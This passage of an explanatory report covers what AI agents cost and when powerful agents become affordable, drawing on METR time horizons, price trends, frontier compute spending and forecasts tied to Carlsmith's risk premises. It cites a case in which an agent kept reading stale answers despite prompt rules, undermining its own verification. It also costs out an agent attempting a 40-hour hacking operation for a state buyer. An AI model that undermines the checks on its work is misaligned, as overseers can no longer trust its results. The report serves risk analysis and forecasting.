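| Task length as a rating | 94% | 9% | 92 hours | 79 hours |

The available data do not show which curve is right. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic curve and found that each fitted seven of the language models better than the other did. The choice of curve also matters for short tasks that must succeed almost every time. An agent with a four-hour horizon would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to about three and a half minutes if its failure rate is constant, but only up to about 12 seconds under the Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

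Even a perfect fit to the Weibull curve would not show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the same curve can arise if every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are harder than others. The long tasks agents complete are then mostly the easy ones, so the average failure rate appears to fall with length. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

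If tasks differ in difficulty, a failed attempt suggests that the task is hard, so a retry is less likely to succeed than the average success rate implies. Zhao cites a reanalysis of METR's data in which repeated runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. The formula for cost per success therefore understates the cost of retrying until the agent succeeds. It is safer to allow one or two attempts and then hand the task to a person.

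### Errors that nobody notices, and tasks in pieces

The calculations so far assume that checking catches every failure. If the reviewer instead misses one failure in ten and never rejects good work, 91% of the work that passes on four-hour tasks is good. On 16-hour tasks, failures outnumber successes by 15 to one, so only 40% of what passes is good. Agents are therefore affordable on tasks well beyond their time horizon only where checking is almost perfect, as it can be for a mathematical proof.

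An agent can also undermine the check. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), prompt instructions were not enough to stop an agent from reading stale answers, so the researchers had to enforce their rules in the software and recompute the results independently of the agent. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) notes that a setup with a lower price per run can raise total spending, because bad work that gets through has to be redone later.

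Splitting a long task into pieces could greatly reduce its cost. With a constant failure rate and a $60 check on each attempt, a 24-hour task costs $11,520 per success if the agent does it in one go, compared with $2,880 for a person. Six four-hour pieces, each checked and repeated until it is right, cost the agent $960. If every long task divided this neatly, agents could be cheaper than people for tasks of any length. The saving is much smaller under the Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6, where the undivided task costs only about $1,370.

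Zhao's experiments give some direct evidence on splitting tasks. He gave small open-weight models long chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the result of the one before. One model, Qwen3-8B, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there. When the same steps were the first half of a 48-step task, it got them right in only 573 of 800. Its accuracy fell mostly because it had to work from longer lists of numbers. When Zhao gave the model the second half as a separate task, starting from the correct halfway result, its error rate returned to the level of a short task.

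These were arithmetic exercises for small models, not jobs for agents, but they show that splitting a task requires someone to supply a correct halfway result. A programmer can test one part of a program before asking for the next, but it is much harder to verify the first third of a business strategy. Someone also has to divide the work and make sure the pieces fit together, and the $960 doesn't include those costs.

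### What a buyer seeking power would pay

An employer has little reason to pay more for an agent's work than a person would charge. A state or company that wants power has reason to pay much more, because the result may be worth far more than the wages of the people who could produce it. A participant in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* doubts that, even in ordinary business, a task that takes twice as long is worth exactly twice as much. Some buyers may also prefer an agent to people at any wage, because people can refuse an order, leak a secret or leave for a rival.

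The same agent, with a four-hour horizon and a running cost of $5 per task-hour, could also attempt a 40-hour hacking operation. If its failure rate is constant, it would need 1,024 attempts on average, at $200 each, or $204,800 in total. A person would cost $4,800. No ordinary employer would choose the agent, but an intelligence service that valued the result at $10 million and had nobody able to do the job might consider it cheap. Checking the attempts would add little to the total, because an attacker can usually tell whether an intrusion has worked.

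How much further a large budget extends an agent's range depends on which curve is right. With a constant failure rate, spending a billion dollars per success would extend the range only to about 85 hours. If task length works like a rating, the same spending would extend it to about 28,000 hours, or 14 years of full-time work. Nobody has data on agents doing tasks anywhere near that long, so the second estimate is mainly useful as a warning against extrapolating.

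Both calculations also assume that the buyer can keep trying, but a buyer attempting to gain power often can't. A failed intrusion may alert the defenders, and a government that botches a covert operation may start a war. If failure would harm the buyer as much as success would help, the attempt is worth making only if the agent would succeed more than half the time. The longest task worth attempting is then the agent's time horizon, however much money the buyer has.

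## What agents cost to build and run, and how fast that changes

The price of getting an AI to reach a given test score has been falling roughly tenfold a year. Meanwhile, the companies that build the best models increase their spending on computing several-fold each year, and customers' total spending is also rising. The falling price affects how soon people other than an agent's first owner can afford it, and the rising spending affects who can build it.

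A made-up example shows how the two trends fit together. Suppose technical progress makes any given model ten times cheaper to run each year, but each new generation of models needs 30 times as much computing per task as the last. The cost of one task would then change like this:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation model | $10 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Second-generation model | not yet built | $30 | $3 |
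| Third-generation model | not yet built | not yet built | $90 |

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found that the price of a fixed level of AI performance fell by a factor of five to ten a year. In the same data, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of three to 18 a year.

### How fast a fixed level of ability gets cheaper

Epoch AI chooses a benchmark score and finds the cheapest way to reach it at each date. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) applies this method to five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. On one of them, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science called GPQA Diamond, a version of OpenAI's o3 released in January 2025 could score 75% for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

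The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by an average of 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. The rate varies by subject and over time, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics, but only seven- to tenfold in games. They fell fastest when a score was new, at 75-fold a year, and had slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because the first company to reach a score can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

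Gundlach and colleagues used a regression instead. They recovered old price lists from the Internet Archive for April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark. They then fitted the equation

log(price) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ log(*s*/(1 − *s*)) + *β*₂*t*,

where *s* is the model's score and *t* is the date. The number *β*₂ shows how the price changes over time for models with the same score. The main estimates leave out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one, since few buyers would choose it. The price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems, and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults.

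Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models to find out how much of this came from better algorithms. Anyone with the hardware can offer these models to customers, so competition should keep their price close to the cost of running them. Their price fell about 4.6-fold a year. Hardware costs fell about 30% a year, which leaves a roughly threefold yearly fall for algorithms, counting better training data and model designs that do less computing per token as algorithms.

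The rest of the fall on the mathematics problems probably came partly from sellers accepting lower profits. They can't do that indefinitely, so the open-weight figure is a better guide to how long the decline can last.

### Why the estimates differ

Earlier estimates were much higher. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that prices fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, but it compared prices per token. Newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so the price per token can fall much faster than the price per answer. Gundlach and colleagues count these extra tokens. Their study also starts later, so it misses the first year or so after ChatGPT's release, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

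How fast prices fall also depends heavily on the score chosen. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for models in the top band of GPQA scores, but only 1.7-fold a year for those in the bottom band.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives a much lower estimate of how fast prices fall. It adjusts prices for quality, as statistics offices do for computers and cars. Using 21,024 list prices and a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores, it estimates that the price per token for models of equal capability fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Other reasonable ways of handling errors in the capability scale give estimates from 29% to 59%.

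Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, whereas Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model at each score. The average list price rose by about 7% a year, so buyers got better value only because new models were more capable than old ones at a similar price. Half of the index's total fall came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall between January and July 2026.

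Suppose the first agent able to do some important job costs 100 times what most buyers would pay. The wait for a 100-fold fall depends heavily on which estimate applies:

| Estimate | What it measures | Annual fall | Time to fall 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a score | 13-fold | 1.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run at a given score | 5- to 10-fold | 2 to 2.9 years |
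| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only | The same for open-weight models, without hardware gains | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| Zhu | List price per token at equal capability | 1.7-fold | 9 years |

For a buyer who needs one particular ability and can switch suppliers, the first two rows are a better guide than the last. But all four rows are based on benchmarks, and the price of an agent's work may not follow the price of reaching a given benchmark score.

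### Where benchmark prices mislead

Cheap models may score well because the test questions, or close copies, were in their training data. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the nine benchmarks where the check was possible. Dropping those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but under one statistical treatment it reduced the estimated annual price fall from 53% to 30%. A benchmark that ranks models well can therefore still give a misleading estimate of how fast prices are falling.

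Answering exam questions is also unlike an agent's work. Of the three benchmarks Gundlach and colleagues used, SWE-bench Verified is the closest to paid work, but the estimate for it is so uncertain that the price may not have fallen at all. Zhu also found no clear fall in the price per completed task, but this result is weak because its token counts all came from one measurement in mid-2026 and covered few of the models in Epoch AI's data.

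A reader of Roodman and Bye commented that real work also requires retries, verification and a person to sign off on the result, and predicted that the full price would fall much more slowly. This is likely wherever people do the checking, because their wages don't fall with the price of tokens. In the previous section's example of a $60 check on each attempt, the check already cost more than the computing for any task shorter than 12 hours.

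On one real agent task, breaking into the AI Security Institute's simulated company network, the median cost fell 61% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, but two models on one network can't establish a trend.

List prices can also differ from what customers pay. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the effective price businesses paid had fallen since the start of August by 38% for OpenAI and 22% for Anthropic. Technical progress alone is unlikely to explain drops this large in under six weeks, and competition between the two companies probably played a part.

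### Why customers' bills rise as prices fall

A customer's bill rises when use grows faster than the price falls. If the price falls tenfold and use grows 15-fold, the bill goes up by half. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that this is happening across the industry, where total spending keeps climbing even though computing costs are falling sharply. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

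As computing gets cheaper and running costs fall, the break-even length of a task rises, so more tasks are worth giving to an agent. Customers also tend to move to the newest model, which usually costs about as much per token as the one it replaces and may use many more tokens. An agent that works for hours, checks its own output and starts again uses far more tokens than a chatbot that answers once.

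Some of the progress in AI comes from spending more on each answer. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the GPQA Diamond benchmark constant, scores improved only about half as fast as when costs could rise. The effect was much smaller for mathematics and software. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles.

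Gundlach and colleagues warn that if the best models keep getting more expensive to run, access to them may become concentrated among people and organisations with large budgets. Carlsmith's first premise would still hold, because it requires only one actor who can pay.

### Whether an hour of agent work is getting more expensive

Ord argues that the key measure for agents is their "hourly" cost, which is the cost of attempting a task as long as the agent's time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon in hours of human work. If the horizon and the cost of such a task both triple in a year, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, each new agent can do longer tasks but is less competitive with a human worker on price.

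Ord had reason to suspect that costs were growing quickly. Over about seven years, the number of parameters in leading models had grown about 4,000-fold, and the number of tokens they generated per task had grown about 100,000-fold. Efficiency gains had offset an unknown part of the resulting increase in cost.

METR could not give Ord the cost of each time horizon, because it measures the best an agent can do by letting it keep spending until more spending stops helping, and sometimes for long after that. Ord instead used a METR chart that shows how the time horizon grows as the spending limit rises. An agent's horizon rises quickly at first and then levels off. For people the relationship is close to a straight line, because an eight-hour job costs about eight times as much as a one-hour job.

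At the cheapest point on each curve, an hour's work cost between 40 cents, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $40, for o3. A human engineer cost $120. But the agents were much more expensive near the limits of their ability:

- Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its curve began to level off.
- GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks.
- o3 cost $350 an hour at its full time horizon of an hour and a half, where it still failed half the time.

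Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend partly reflects unsustainable spending, and businesses' use of agents will fall further and further behind it. He acknowledges that the chart covers few models and that the OpenAI prices seem to be estimates based on an older model, o1, so the true figures might be several times lower.

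The opposing argument is based on METR's records of individual runs, which include the number of tokens used. Multiplying that number by the token price gives a run's approximate cost, which can be compared with the cost of paying a person to do the same task. On tasks near each model's time horizon, successful runs typically cost about 3% as much as paying a person. That percentage has not risen as time horizons have grown from minutes to hours.

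The same records show what happens if a user refuses to spend more than a set fraction of the human cost. For a given length of task, the chance of an affordable success is

P(success) × P(cost within the limit, given success).

The affordable time horizon is the length of the longest task that an agent has at least a 50% chance of completing within a given spending limit. With no limit, the horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. With spending limited to 1/32 of what a human would cost, it is somewhat shorter at any given date but has doubled almost as fast.

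Both sides use data from METR but define cost differently. Ord's figure is based on the spending limit, the most an agent may spend on any task, while the reply uses what the agent actually spent. The difference is large because a model's time horizon comes from a curve fitted to all its results, including successes on tasks much longer than the horizon. Raising GPT-5's limit above $10 mostly helped it finish tasks that take a person four to 16 hours. Ord's method divides a limit high enough for those tasks by a horizon of about two hours. When GPT-5 succeeded on a task of one to two hours, the median cost was $1.29.

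The reply is right about this, since users pay for the tokens an agent uses, not for the limit they set. But 3% is too low an estimate of the cost per success, because it leaves out failed runs, and agents probably succeed more often on cheaper tasks. If a failed run costs as much as a successful one, the cost per success at the time horizon is about 6% of the human cost, excluding the cost of checking the work. Failed runs were expensive for some reasoning models, including o1 and o3.

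The token prices are also approximate, and METR ran different models with different supporting software. These problems make the exact percentage doubtful, but they would have to get steadily worse with each generation to hide a steep rise in costs. The reply is therefore more convincing, at least for software tasks that a program can grade. Measuring the total cost of every attempt at week-long tasks, including failures, would be a much stronger test, because the newest agents now work on tasks of that length.

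### What it costs to build the best models

Developers rarely publish the cost of training a particular model. That cost includes staff and many earlier experiments as well as the final training run. A company's total spending on computing covers both training and serving customers, so it is an upper limit on what the company spent on computing for training.

Anthropic's accounts are now unusually informative because the company has filed to sell shares to the public. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the figure for all of 2023 at $433 million. OpenAI's spending on computing has been tripling each year, and Epoch AI says the company has committed about $50 billion for 2026.

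Building and serving a family of frontier models costs tens of billions of dollars a year in computing. This is far beyond a university or an ordinary company, but several technology companies and many governments could afford it. If a powerful agent cost ten times as much to develop, far fewer could afford it, though the richest states still could.

Most of the money goes on hardware. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, then $0.9 billion a year to operate. To recover the investment in five years, the owner would have to earn about $8.5 billion a year, before interest. A developer can rent computing instead, but renting at short notice is expensive. Anthropic's $9.9 billion included $5 billion for short-term computing, which cost significantly more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts.

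Once a model exists, the same hardware can run many copies of it. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running an agent depends heavily on how much memory a chip has and how fast it can move data, so better memory can help more than faster arithmetic. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million frontier agents at once. The first owner of a powerful agent might therefore have something closer to a large workforce than a single expert.

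### Whether the spending can last

Most of the money for data centres comes from a few very large companies. Mantell and Stewart reported in June that the biggest cloud companies were on course to invest $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI expected the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building at the same rate.

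The developers depend on fast growth too. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, but its growth slowed and it returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Computing costs rose to 58% of revenue, from 48% in the previous quarter.

By the end of October 2026, Anthropic had also committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About half, $451.6 billion, is due by the end of 2030. That averages roughly $107 billion a year, more than the company's revenue at October's rate of $81 billion a year. To keep computing at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $185 billion a year, a little over twice October's rate.

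Doubling is plausible for a company that expected revenue of only $4.5 billion in 2025. In August, Epoch AI used Anthropic as a case study and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing. The later third-quarter results make that conclusion somewhat less certain, because the company's costs grew faster than its revenue.

Even with willing lenders, the present growth rate can't last long. If Anthropic's spending on computing quadrupled twice more, it would reach about $640 billion a year, not far below what all the biggest cloud companies are investing in 2026. Frontier developers can still grow somewhat by taking a larger share of existing capacity, since Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing goes to other uses. But with AI investment already approaching $1 trillion a year, Epoch AI thinks the production of computing power couldn't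 accelerate markedly without dramatic economic changes.

A financing crisis would affect the two cost trends differently. Developers would have to delay or shrink their next models, which could postpone the first powerful agent by years if it needs much more computing than today's models. Existing models would remain, and the data centres would still be there for whoever bought them from the lenders.

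Prices might rise for a while if investors stopped covering the losses, but probably not by enough to undo the long decline. In late 2025, Anthropic's optimistic projection for that year was a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, according to Epoch AI. To cover that loss with the same sales, it would have had to charge a little more than twice as much. A 13-fold annual fall in the price of a given ability would offset that increase in under four months, and a threefold annual fall would offset it in about eight.

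## Forecasts of when powerful agents become affordable

The best hacking agents of 2026 may already meet Carlsmith's definition, but most AI forecasters have something broader in mind, such as a system that could do nearly any intellectual work. They usually predict when such a system will exist without saying what it will cost. The best-known exception is a model that Ajeya Cotra built at Open Philanthropy in 2020 to estimate when somebody could afford the computing to train one.

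### Cotra's model

Cotra shared the model in *Draft report on AI timelines* and warned that its numbers were "very much in flux". The model concerns "transformative" AI, meaning a trained AI system that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if many copies were running. This is probably a higher bar than Carlsmith's.

The first step is to estimate how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020. Nobody had trained one, so Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and made six guesses based on it. Epoch AI lists the middle value of each guess and the weight Cotra gave it:

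| Basis of the guess | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One person's learning from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-like network, lessons of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-like network, lessons of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-like network, lessons of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
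| All the computation done by animals' nervous systems during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that all six guesses are much too low. A "lesson" is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. This takes almost no time for a network that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that runs a company. Longer lessons require more computation, and Cotra considered their length the biggest uncertainty in the model.

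The second step is to project how much computation a developer could buy. Cotra assumed that three things would increase it:

- **Better algorithms** would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.
- **Cheaper hardware** would halve the price of computation about every two and a half years, until the price had fallen a million-fold.
- **Larger budgets** would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Cotra based this limit on past projects such as the development of the atomic bomb.

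If *C* is the number of operations needed with 2020 methods, training becomes affordable in the first year when

budget × operations per dollar × algorithmic improvement since 2020 ≥ *C*.

Because *C* is so uncertain, the model produces a range of possible dates. It gave about an 8% chance that training would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra chose 2050 as her median estimate.

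### A worked example

Suppose that training a powerful agent takes 100 times as much computation as the largest budget can buy today. Spending grows 2.4-fold a year, hardware gives 1.37 times as much computation per dollar each year, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these multiply what a developer can do by 2.4 × 1.37 × 3, or about 9.9 a year. The shortfall closes in

log 100 / log 9.9,

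which is about two years. If spending stops growing, the other two trends still give a 4.1-fold gain each year, and the wait is a little over three years.

| Combined growth per year | 100-fold shortfall | Million-fold shortfall | Trillion-fold shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue (9.9-fold) | 2 years | 6 years | 12 years |
| Spending stalls (4.1-fold) | 3.3 years | 10 years | 20 years |
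| Spending stalls and algorithms improve only 1.5-fold (2.1-fold) | 6.4 years | 19 years | 38 years |

The bottom row matters because the trends affect one another. Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* cites some evidence that researchers need more and more computation to discover better algorithms, so a stall in spending could also slow algorithmic progress.

Spending is probably still well short of Cotra's limit of roughly $300 billion for the United States. Epoch AI projected that the hardware used to train the largest models of 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but because that hardware also does other work, each model's share of the cost would be only billions. If it grew 2.4-fold a year, a $3 billion training budget would reach $300 billion in a little over five years.

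Cotra's model forecasts when somebody could pay for the training, which may be earlier than when anybody does. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* that building such a system and putting it to work could take up to four more years. Carlsmith's first premise requires only that somebody could afford to train and run the system, but Cotra's model leaves out the running costs.

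### Why the model was about 20 years late

Few forecasters still expect to wait until the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from February 2026, attributes most of the error in Cotra's forecast to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She was close on budgets and hardware prices, but she assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's later data showed them improving threefold. Because of this and a few smaller errors in the same direction, the model predicted that developers' effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

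GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train, and the most heavily weighted guess in the table is about 300 billion times larger. At 3.6-fold growth a year, developers would reach that amount in 21 years, by 2041, while 10.7-fold growth would bring the date forward to 2031. Cotra's own median was later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow after 2025. When John Crox put Epoch AI's rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, its estimate moved from 2043 to 2030.

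Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition. The study found that the best program of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, a 2012 program, to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers had no simple test of it to aim at. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra wrote in the report that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

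### Objections to anchoring on the brain

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, rejected the whole approach and expected AI sooner. He argued that nobody knew how the brain's computation related to the amount a developer would need, and that averaging six guesses does not help if none of them has any connection to the answer.

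*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* explains that combining rough guesses can work. If someone multiplies five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the result is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But this fails if even one guess is unrelated to reality. The evolution guess is the most obvious candidate. It assumes that our average ancestor did as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm, and it is hard to see why the total for all those worms would be relevant to a developer.

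Astral Codex Ten replies that the extreme guesses cancel out, and that the date barely changes if we keep only the most plausible one, a model with about the computing power of a human brain, trained on tasks that take hours to days. The critics answer that a method that produces absurd numbers at both extremes gives little reason to trust its middle estimates. They are right about the method, but the date is less sensitive to it than they imply. At recent growth rates, a tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by only about a year, while getting the growth rate wrong moved it by a decade or more.

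Yudkowsky also expected a new method to make the calculation irrelevant. People dispute whether that has happened, because much recent progress has come from models that do more computation when they answer. GPT-5 probably took less than about ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, while each earlier generation had taken about 100 times as much as the last. Astral Codex Ten considers this a minor bend in the trend. It matters more for affordability, because it moves part of the cost from training AI systems to running them, and Cotra's model doesn't include the cost of running them.

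Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, defended a more modest use of the model. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he complained that most of Yudkowsky's critique was aimed at assumptions the report does not make. *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* explains why he still found the method useful despite agreeing with most of the criticisms. Training one giant model with known methods is a brute-force route, so a cleverer route should only make the date earlier. The model has held up well as a rough upper limit but less well as a probability distribution, since it gave less than a 10% chance to dates that are now ordinary forecasts. Hobbhahn had warned about this in 2022, pointing out that the model used single fixed values for rates that were uncertain and could change.

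### Surveys, panels and prediction platforms

Surveys of AI researchers rely on the assumption that people who work on a technology can judge how fast it will advance. The largest series, conducted in 2016, 2022 and 2023, polled people who had published at leading AI conferences. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes how each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and how the analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves into a forecast. Both steps involve choices that affect the result.

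The wording of the question affects the forecasts even more. In the 2023 round of the survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When asked about full automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, they gave a 50% chance by 2116.

Another survey, in December 2024, asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, 28 years earlier, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

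The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month, which makes it easier to see when their views change. It also includes members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The experts disagreed widely. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter gave an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30%.

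LEAP's panel predicted that 23% of its own members would say in 2030 that the "rapid" scenario for AI progress best matched events. This figure is widely repeated as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, which is not quite the same. Someone could expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario and still be almost sure that the majority would choose a slower one. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* now gives the figure in the original wording, after a reader pointed out the problem.

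On a prediction platform, anyone can enter and revise a forecast, and the platform combines the forecasts and scores their accuracy. Relying on these platforms for long-range forecasts assumes that people who are good at predicting events months away are also good at predicting events decades away. In December 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus, the best-known platform, was that the first general AI system would arrive in 2031. To count, the system must be able to assemble a complicated model car, among other things, so an agent could meet Carlsmith's definition years before the question resolves.

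### Extrapolating time horizons

A more mechanical method is to extend METR's time-horizon trend. It assumes that the trend will continue, and that some particular horizon marks the ability we care about. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows from *h* to *H* in

*d* × log₂(*H*/*h*)

months. Starting from 40 hours, with a doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach a working month in about seven months and a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20, or mid-2028. If the doubling time went back to seven months, a working year would take until early 2030.

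Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes forecasts and scenarios, have used this method to forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that the leading AI company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group cut its estimate of the doubling time to between four and four and a half months, and Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028.

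By August, the group saw "huge weaknesses" in the method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether the doubling time should keep shrinking, which can change the forecast enormously.

### Models in which AI speeds up its own development

The group now prefers to measure uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The simplest version of the model assumes that the excess of uplift over one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated in August that uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would need an uplift of 20. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder in May 2028.

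The forecast is weakest in its estimate of today's uplift, because people's impressions of how much AI helps them are unreliable. Anthropic's staff estimated an uplift of about 4 in an internal survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study measured only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these numbers were too low because AI enthusiasts were less willing to take part. An uplift of 1.2 would push the date back to spring 2029. So even a large disagreement about today's uplift changes the forecast by less than two years, provided the trend continues.

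The full model adds a feedback loop in which AI takes over more of the research, so the next generation arrives sooner and speeds up research further. The newest version, published on 10 November, is the most aggressive forecast from any of these methods. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as the point when a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

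A single estimate therefore changed the forecast a lot, and METR would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. METR published quickly and says the modelling may contain errors. It also assumes that nobody will deliberately slow down and that developers will want to go as fast as they can. The latter is close to assuming Carlsmith's second premise.

### What reviewers and superforecasters thought of Carlsmith's premises

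Most of these forecasts concern milestones other than APS systems. Some of the few direct estimates come from people who reviewed Carlsmith's report. Twelve reviewers gave a probability for the first premise, and 11 gave a separate one for the second. Open Philanthropy later paid for reviews by superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. Twenty-one of them answered alone in September 2022. They and others then debated the questions online and gave final answers in May 2023.

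| | Feasible and affordable by 2070 | Strong incentives, if so |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% |
| Reviewers, median | 70% | 80% |
| Reviewers, range | 10% to over 99% | 20% to 90% |
| Superforecasters alone, median | 67.5% | 85% |
| Superforecasters after debate, median | 80% | 90% |

The reviewers who gave the first premise the lowest probabilities mainly expected AI to take longer. They were the philosopher David Wallace (10%), the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (25%) and the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (30%). Wallace also suspected that people would have to understand AI's goals before they could build APS systems. Kokotajlo, who gave the premise 77%, already had a median forecast of 2030.

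Doubts about the second premise were more about its content. Thorstad gave it a probability of only 20% and wanted Carlsmith to be clearer about what agentic planning is and how broad strategic awareness has to be. An anonymous reviewer who gave 50% thought that demand for machine learning might slow down. Garfinkel accepted 80% but asked what difference it would make if developers built systems out of separate modules.

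Definitions also account for some of the disagreement about the first premise. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers because "strategic awareness" could mean two things. As a group, the superforecasters gave only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, half their figure for APS systems. Both numbers can be right if general intelligence requires much more capability, but Carlsmith wondered whether the difference in definitions justified such a large gap.

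The superforecasters ended up more confident than Carlsmith in these two premises. Multiplying their final medians gives a 72% chance that both are true, compared with his 52%. But their overall probability of catastrophe was much lower, at 1% compared with his 5%, because they doubted the later steps of the argument. They also gave general intelligence only a 12% chance of arriving by 2043, which now looks very cautious.

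### How well earlier forecasts have done

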